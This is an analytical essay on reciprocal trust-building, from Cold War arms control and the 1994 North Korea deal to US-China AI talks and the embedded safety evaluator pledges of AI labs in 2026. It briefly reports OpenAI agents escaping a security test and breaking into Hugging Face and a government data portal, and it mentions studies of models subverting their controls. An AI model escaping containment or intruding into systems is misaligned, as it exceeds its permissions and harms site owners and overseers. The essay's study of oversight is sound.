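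- continue for some time without a response, and take bigger risks only after getting one.

Osgood also wanted the steps to come from different fields, such as trade, science and arms, so that they would not gradually weaken any single part of a country's defences. If the rival took advantage of a step, the country that had made it would resist firmly, but only enough to restore the earlier position.

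| | Conditional commitment | Tit-for-tat | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move | Promise to act if the rival does | Cooperate once | Announce a small concession and make it |
| If the rival doesn't respond | Do nothing | Stop cooperating | Make more small concessions for a while |
| If the rival responds | Carry out the promise | Keep cooperating | Make a larger concession |

Osgood wanted governments to persist because a suspicious rival can easily dismiss one concession as a trick. But each unanswered concession is evidence that the rival will never respond. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is open to cooperation, and that such a rival would answer any one concession half the time. The government loses 1 unit if a concession goes unanswered and gains 20 if cooperation starts. The first concession then has an expected gain of 3 and an expected loss of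 0.85. After two unanswered concessions, the chance that the rival is open to cooperation has fallen to about 10%, so a third barely breaks even and a fourth would lose more than it gained on average.

A rival also has less reason to reciprocate concessions if it expects them to continue anyway. Small steps limit what a rival can take, but the rival has a reason to reciprocate only if it thinks the concessions might stop or grow.

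Laboratory tests with scripted opponents can't settle how real governments would behave. The Cold War offers a few cases, though none of the leaders followed Osgood's rules exactly.

### Kennedy and the test ban of 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy called on Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He also said the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't, and a series of moves followed the speech.

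| Date in 1963 | Move |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy announces the halt to atmospheric tests and new test-ban talks in Moscow |
| June | Soviet newspapers print his speech in full, and the Soviet Union stops jamming Voice of America broadcasts |
| 20 June | The two governments sign an agreement to set up a hotline |
| 2 July | Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposes a ban that leaves out underground tests |
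| 5 August | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union |
| 17 October | Both superpowers support a UN resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit |

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a partial test of the idea that unilateral gestures can reduce tension. The Soviet Union answered most of the American moves, and relations improved before either side had given up anything of much military value. Etzioni acknowledged that the United States gave up little with its first move, because it had recently finished a series of tests and its scientists needed time to work through the data.

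The timing is a reason not to give the speech too much credit. The two sides had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and Khrushchev had agreed two days before Kennedy spoke to receive American and British negotiators in Moscow. Both leaders had come close to nuclear war over Cuba, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to want calmer relations with the West.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that the thaw rested instead on a settlement over Germany, under which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons and American troops would stay. On that reading, the two sides cooperated because they had resolved their main dispute. Friendly gestures would have made the settlement easier to reach, but couldn't have replaced it.

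The treaty also did not require on-site inspections, the step that needed the most trust. American negotiators had wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to detect underground tests, while Khrushchev had offered two or three. The final treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

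The evidence therefore supports a modest claim for GRIT. Kennedy's speech probably helped two governments that already wanted an agreement reach one quickly. It is much weaker evidence that gestures can persuade a government that doesn't want an agreement to seek one.

### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev followed Osgood's rules more closely than Kennedy had, and got less in return. In July 1985, four months after taking power, he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States stopped testing too.

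President Ronald Reagan's administration refused to pause American nuclear tests. American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, so it gave up little by pausing. They also said that the United States would need to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and doubted that they could detect every Soviet test. Reagan instead invited Soviet experts to measure the force of an explosion at the American test site in Nevada.

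Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times. In 1986 he made it easier to check by letting American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after almost 19 months.

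The moratorium shows the limits of persistence. Mistrust wasn't the only obstacle, because Reagan's government preferred both sides testing to both sides stopping, in terms of the payoff tables, and reassurance couldn't change that preference. Repeating the same concession also gave American officials no new reason to change their view of why Gorbachev had made it.

His later concessions were harder to dismiss. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side let the other's inspectors onto its territory. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 soldiers without asking for an equal cut. Kydd counts such moves as costly signals and uses the end of the Cold War as his main example. Alan Collins (1998), in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the End of the Cold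 War*, also argues that conciliatory initiatives played an important role.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put more weight on economics, arguing in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that a stagnating Soviet economy could no longer support the rivalry. The two explanations are compatible, since a leader who cuts his army for economic reasons can still reassure his rivals by doing it. But a different leader with a healthier economy might not have made the cuts, leaving rivals without that reassurance.

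### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

In the autumn of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union came closest to what Osgood had in mind. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He said he would go ahead with these steps and invited the Soviet Union to do the same.

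Gorbachev replied on 5 October, eight days later. He promised to destroy the same kinds of ground weapons, take tactical weapons off ships and submarines, and stand down Soviet bombers, and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, each announced further cuts. By some estimates, the two sides withdrew as many as 17,000 tactical weapons. The START treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

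Bush had an urgent reason to move without a treaty. Five weeks earlier, hardliners in Moscow had failed to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet republics were breaking away with thousands of nuclear weapons on their territory. American officials and Gorbachev both wanted those weapons in secure storage before somebody lost or stole them. The United States also had little use left for short-range nuclear weapons in Europe, since the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance they were meant to stop, had dissolved in July.

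Changed interests were therefore a major reason for the withdrawals. Trust also contributed to these steps, more than it resulted from them. Bush probably would not have acted alone if he had still expected a Soviet attack, and three years of missile inspections had given both militaries some practice at cooperating.

Moving quickly meant that neither side got the right to inspect what the other had done. American officials later complained that Russia hadn't finished destroying its ground weapons, while Russia said it had largely kept its word, and nobody could settle the argument. Each president could also have reversed his steps without breaking a treaty. The arrangement was safe enough for weapons that both sides were ready to give up, but it would have been a poor model for weapons they still wanted.

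### Step for step with North Korea

Unlike the 1991 withdrawals, the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on 21 October 1994, set out a detailed sequence of steps. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and President Bill Clinton's government had considered bombing it that summer. Under the deal, North Korea would give up its plutonium programme in exchange for energy and better relations.

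| Stage | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant, with inspectors watching | Supply up to 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and begin to ease trade restrictions |
| Once much of the work on two new power reactors is done | Lets inspectors investigate its past nuclear work | Deliver the new reactors' nuclear components |
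| At the end | Finishes dismantling the frozen plants | Finish the new reactors |

North Korea kept the plants at Yongbyon frozen for eight years, but the other steps in the deal fell behind schedule. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. Oil deliveries often came late, and the United States didn't lift most of its trade restrictions until 2000. The target date for the new reactors was 2003, but builders didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002.

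Meanwhile, North Korea had been buying equipment to enrich uranium, another way to make bomb fuel. American diplomats confronted North Korean officials about this in October 2002. The Americans said the officials admitted it, but North Korea denied that they had. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

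Supporters and critics of the deal still disagree about who broke it first. Critics say that North Korea never meant to give up the bomb and used the freeze to collect oil while it worked on uranium. Supporters such as Leon Sigal, whose *Disarming Strangers* (1998) credits cooperation with ending the 1994 crisis, reply that the United States was slow to deliver and that North Korea hedged in response. Both readings fit the record because delay and bad faith look alike to the other side. By the time of the confrontation, each government had kept several of its promises late or not at all.

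The design made this worse. The early steps were easy to monitor but also easy to reverse, while the most valuable ones, a full account of past nuclear work and the delivery of reactor parts, came years later. A government that doubts it will reach the last stage has good reason to prepare for failure. Inspectors also monitored only Yongbyon, and enrichment equipment is much easier to hide than a reactor.

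Eight years of kept commitments at Yongbyon didn't make either side trust the other. The freeze lasted because both governments preferred it to a war or an open arms race, and it ended soon after President George W. Bush's administration chose pressure instead. It still delayed North Korea's plutonium programme by most of a decade, even though the two governments had almost no trust in each other.

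Rival states often reciprocate each other's actions. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman analysed decades of dealings among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and found that cooperative acts tended to draw cooperative replies. However, governments that simply reward whatever suits them would produce the same pattern.

### The first US-China steps on AI

The United States and China have begun a similar sequence on AI. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years. On Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a guest named Edelman said that the talks rest on mutual interest and that the two governments don't trust each other on these issues.

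Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official talks to a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023. Diplomats held one session in May 2024. Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

That commitment required almost nothing new of the United States, which had adopted the same rule for itself in 2022. Neither government offered the other a way to check it, so a state that planned to automate its nuclear forces could have signed it just as easily. It was still useful for both governments to say publicly that they saw the same danger.

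No further official talks followed for some time. In May 2026, just after President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* reported that he and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety.

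Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade negotiations, set up the dialogue during trade talks from 20 to 23 September and had a first session, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi then visited Washington, where the leaders agreed to hold another session in November and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists both agreements and a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

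Putting the dialogue under the trade negotiators gives AI a place on the agenda of two officials who meet often and report to their leaders, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the dialogue. A separate dispute interrupted other talks in July 2024, when China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

### What happened in Shenzhen

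Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The day after, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved" in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring at one point to any military decision and at others only to major operations. The broader commitment would cover a missile battery that shoots down incoming drones without waiting for an operator, and the narrower one probably wouldn't.

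The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control. The report doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's own view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

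The two governments' accounts of the September agreements are much closer. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they differ mainly over terminology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported.

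| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | An AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
| Channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military decisions (November) | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved | Xi said AI must always stay under human control, with no mention of the military |

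The difference over names is harmless, but the one over military decisions matters more, because a government can't break a commitment it never acknowledged making. If a Chinese commander lets software choose and strike a target, Beijing could truthfully say that its published record contains no promise about it. A future American president could say the same, because a remark in a television interview isn't binding.

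Even an agreed text would leave many questions unanswered. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with humans. Having an officer approve every recommendation within two seconds would involve a human in the decision, but it would not reassure a rival.

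### Are the dialogue and the channel operating?

By 25 November, neither government had announced a separate November session of the dialogue or said that the incident channel was open. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen may have been the promised exchange. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the meeting would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese report of the meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor any exchange of testing methods.

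The channel is still incomplete. After the September summit, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. This was still unclear two months later, two days before the leaders met, when *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

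The delay in setting up the AI channel isn't yet unusual, since only 61 days had passed between the White House announcement and 25 November. The American and Soviet governments opened their hotline on 30 August 1963, 71 days after signing the agreement. But that agreement had already specified the circuits and equipment, and nothing public suggests that Washington and Beijing have settled such details.

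A direct line between rival states can prevent a misunderstanding only if both sides treat answering it as a duty, even when they are angry. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

The trade side of the same summits has moved faster. The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed to set up in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). George Chen, a consultant, told Ng that the two sides might want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, because early results could build trust. Schelling likewise advised settling minor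 matters first. But it's not obvious that more farm trade would make either government more willing to discuss its most advanced AI models.

### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. The rule, which took effect on the day of the summit, requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

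The rule didn't break any AI agreement, since the United States had never promised to relax its controls. It also has a defensible purpose within a trust-building scheme, because a country that keeps its lead in chips can more safely take risks in talks. Osgood similarly wanted governments to keep their means of defence. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, made a similar point in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve the discussions.

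Chinese officials may see the same policy as a reason not to engage. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times before the American midterm elections said that Washington wanted the greatest political gain while giving up as little as possible, and would concede nothing on export controls, which China cares about most. If Chinese officials agree with him, they will learn very little about Washington's intentions from its offers to discuss safety.

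Trump may have made a small concession that he didn't present as one. According to HeadTopics, American media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits, and he told reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". Osgood would have wanted him to announce such a delay, say how long it would last, and invite a response. China had no way to answer a concession that the White House hadn't acknowledged, especially one that came alongside a new restriction.

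Permission to buy older chips hasn't been much of a concession either. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and Bessent told CNBC that they had ordered very few while China tries to build its own. After returning home, Trump said he would keep the restrictions and that "whoever wins SI wins", though he also said the two countries could develop safeguards together, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported.

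### Which steps would an untrustworthy government refuse?

A step builds trust if a government that wasn't planning to cooperate would avoid it, and if the other side can see whether it happened. The US-China steps on AI mostly meet neither condition.

| Step | Cost to an untrustworthy government | Can the other side check it? | Have both sides taken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | Almost none | No | Yes, in words |
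| AI dialogue, 2026 | Officials' time | Yes, by attending | Yes, at least one session |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Little until a serious incident | Only whether the line works | Both have agreed to it, but neither has said it is open |
| Human involvement in military decisions, 2026 | Little in peacetime | No | Only the American side has described it |

The commitments do seem to widen, from nuclear weapons in 2024 to major military operations in 2026. But in an iterated trust kickstarter, each side extends more trust because it has seen the other keep the previous commitment, and neither government has seen that here. Nothing suggests that China or the United States broke the 2024 nuclear commitment, but neither could have caught the other if it had, so two years without a known violation are no reason to be more confident about the broader commitment.

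The military commitment might become a disadvantage in a war. VOA reported Liao's view that China's armed forces have been trying to use AI to make decisions faster than an opponent, and a rule that slowed them down would be a real sacrifice. But no one can observe whether they follow the rule. Even an inspector with access to a command system would see only what the software could do that day, and an officer could take seconds to change the setting that requires human approval.

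The incident channel is more promising, because a government that sent a serious alert would have something to lose. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked how either government could assure the other that a similar intrusion into the other's infrastructure wasn't a deliberate attack. By reporting such an incident before the other side discovered it, a government would admit a failure by one of its own companies and give up the chance to deny any involvement, which a government with hostile plans would want to keep.

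The two governments could make the channel easier to check without waiting for an accident. They could publish what counts as an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, and exchange test messages on a schedule, as the operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline do every hour. The other side would notice a missed test and would not be harmed by it. Silence after a real incident would still be hard to interpret, since the other government might be hiding something or its AI company might not have told it.

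The costly reciprocal steps between the United States and China are in trade. Each has offered to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, which the other could quickly verify from customs records. China has also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American manufacturers need, and could reimpose it. These arrangements give each side something to lose, but they aren't secure. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders left Shenzhen without a starting date for the tariff cuts and that the suspension of the mineral ban was due to expire later in November.

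That also gives China a ready way to respond to the new chip rule. If China lets the ban return, the two governments will have answered each other promptly and in kind, but by escalating a dispute over chips and minerals instead of building trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

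## What happened when AI developers matched each other's commitments?

The leading AI companies have also tried reciprocal steps, which are easier to judge than the governments' because the companies published many of the terms. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users do harm. The exchange continued even though Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude earlier that month, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service.

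Each company could see that the other had done its part, and neither risked much, because the models were already on sale. But because the risk was low, the exchange revealed little about either company's intentions, since a developer determined to race could have taken part just as easily.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Restraint is a bigger sacrifice than testing, and Anthropic soon became unwilling to make it alone. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped that commitment and would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

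The change makes later pledges a little less believable, whoever makes them.

In June, Anthropic said it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did. This comes close to a conditional commitment, but it isn't a promise to pause. To turn the statement into an assurance contract, the companies would have to agree on which rivals count, how long a pause lasts and who checks it.

AI company employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July. The letter did not bind their employers, but it may have made cheating harder. A company planning a secret training run would have to either hide it from its employees or trust them to keep it secret, and many of them had publicly asked for the means to slow down.

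### The promise of 12 September

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. The same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", as EconoTimes reported in December in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

This would be a large change. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes terms under which outside assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and the company reviewed and approved whatever they published. In June 2026, OpenAI's legal and communications staff still had to approve a report on its GPT-5.6 Sol model by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI.

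In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they began with two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

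An embedded evaluator would have more time and could see more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after the pledge, describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to employees. They could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which is what a rival would most want to know. Each company had promised embedded evaluators, but Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it.

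Nobody had settled who should pay for it either. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A rival has good reason to discount a favourable report from an assessor whose income depends on the company it assesses.

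### What the two companies delivered

Anthropic was quicker. On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

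Anthropic didn't offer this to everyone. It is setting up three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

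OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, 65 days after the pledge. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, would send six people for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would send a team for six weeks from early December. METR would study a single training run, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, would help monitor training.

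The table compares the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI's post as quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Its findings, without a veto, minus a few narrow categories |
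| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings on released models only |
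| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's work at OpenAI concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. METR had wanted to survey misaligned behaviour more broadly.

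The comparison is unusually direct because METR worked with both companies. OpenAI can't easily attribute the difference to distrust of the evaluator, since it also chose METR, but it might have different secrets to protect or less time to prepare.

Rules about talking to employees matter as much as rules about access to files. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak only to authorised employees the company selects, though it may suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

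Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs aren't in the agreed files, Apollo can't report it. It can only say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and explain how that limited its conclusions.

### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI presents the agreements as a beginning. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't yet on the approved list. It intends to have Transluce return in early 2027 for about eight weeks, with broader access and information about how test results affect decisions to release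 a model.

Some of the terms clearly improve on what OpenAI offered a year earlier. Transluce has editorial control over its report and takes no payment. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. Transluce will also send an unredacted version of its report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so findings redacted from the public version will at least reach some of the people who oversee the company.

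But Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the four projects were worthwhile but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

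Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were harsher. Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that Altman's promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company, he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised the access.

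Former employees may have a grievance, and thezvi reported that the stated reason for the dismissals was improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. But the published terms support the former employees' main complaint. The dismissals could also make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testing needed access equivalent to an employee's. Two months later Apollo accepted less and called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. By 4 December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes reported.

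An evaluator in Apollo's position learns nothing if it refuses weak terms, but if it accepts them, its name makes the arrangement look more credible than it is. Apollo protected itself by insisting on the right to describe its limits in public. Transluce went further and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives companies a reason to refuse less.

### Can anyone say whether the promise was broken?

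OpenAI admitted outside assessors, but they don't have the access that Altman described. Whether this counts as defection depends on what "employee-like" access meant and when it was due, and Altman specified neither in his pledge. Employees such as research scientists, lawyers and receptionists have very different access.

A vague promise makes a shortfall hard to interpret. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. If the promise is vague, perhaps 60% of trustworthy developers and 90% of untrustworthy ones would deliver less than a rival expected. A shortfall then raises the chance that the developer is untrustworthy only from 50% to 60%. If a precise promise meant that only 10% of trustworthy developers fell short, while the rate for untrustworthy ones stayed at 90%, a shortfall would raise that chance to 90%.

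Vagueness also makes it hard to respond when a rival falls short. Anthropic couldn't point to a clause that OpenAI had broken, and shutting out METR in retaliation would have harmed Anthropic's credibility more than it harmed OpenAI. Embedded evaluators are a useful first step partly because a company can benefit from them whatever its rivals do. That makes them easy to adopt, but it leaves a company with little to withhold from a rival that implements them badly.

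A commitment that rivals could match would specify the number of assessors, the systems they can open and the date they start. It would also let the assessors choose whom to interview. METR proposed some of this in October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, when it asked developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. If Amodei and Altman had agreed to a text like that in September, people could have checked its terms to settle the November argument about what Altman meant.

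The exchange still did some good. Altman's pledge gave critics a standard to hold OpenAI to, and by the end of the year METR had agreements with two rival companies. It is harder to tell how much of this came from reciprocity. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure over the Hugging Face attack, and California sued it the week of the announcement, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. It might have invited outside assessors even if Anthropic had done nothing.

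### A delay and a data release

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic took a larger step. On 30 November, Amodei said that the company had postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other companies to do the same. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

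Anthropic's response resembles GRIT more than tit-for-tat, because it followed a disappointing reply with a bigger concession. The six-week delay also set Anthropic back significantly against its competitors. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay is nearly half of it.

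The delay has weaknesses as a signal to rivals. Amodei announced it at the end of the month in which training was due to start, whereas Osgood wanted governments to announce each step beforehand. Outsiders can't be sure the run would otherwise have begun in November. Anthropic also had its own reasons to wait, since it wanted to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. It moved more than 100 employees to safety projects and said it had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. A company that cared only about keeping its secrets might also have paused, though probably not to improve alignment.

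METR's staff could help with the first two of these problems next time. If Anthropic told them in advance when a run was due, they could confirm both the original date and the delay. OpenAI would need a similar arrangement before anyone could recognise a matching delay on its side. By early December, EconoTimes was reporting that OpenAI had proposed limits tied to human capabilities, but that proposal did not itself postpone a run.

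In November, OpenAI made a different kind of gesture by releasing data on the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Outsiders can use these figures to see whether pretraining is improving faster or slower than before, which could help them judge whether a slowdown is working.

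Thezvi called the release "an excellent sign", but it is a modest step towards building trust. Perplexity leaves out most of what reinforcement learning adds, and two companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same text and divide it up in the same way. A rival also can't repeat the measurement on a model that isn't available. Models of technology races suggest that openness about capability can also backfire if it shows two developers that they are almost level.

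### Coordinated pausing

The companies' exchanges so far have mostly concerned who may inspect their work. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a five-stage scheme in which developers would stop work together when one of them finds something dangerous.

1. **Test.** Developers, or outside assessors, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.
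2. **Pause.** If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses some of its work. Depending on the danger, it might stop selling the model, using it internally or training similar ones.
3. **Notify.** The other developers learn about the dangerous capability and pause related work of their own.
4. **Fix.** The developers study the capability and put safety measures in place.
5. **Resume.** Each developer restarts its paused work only after it meets agreed safety thresholds.

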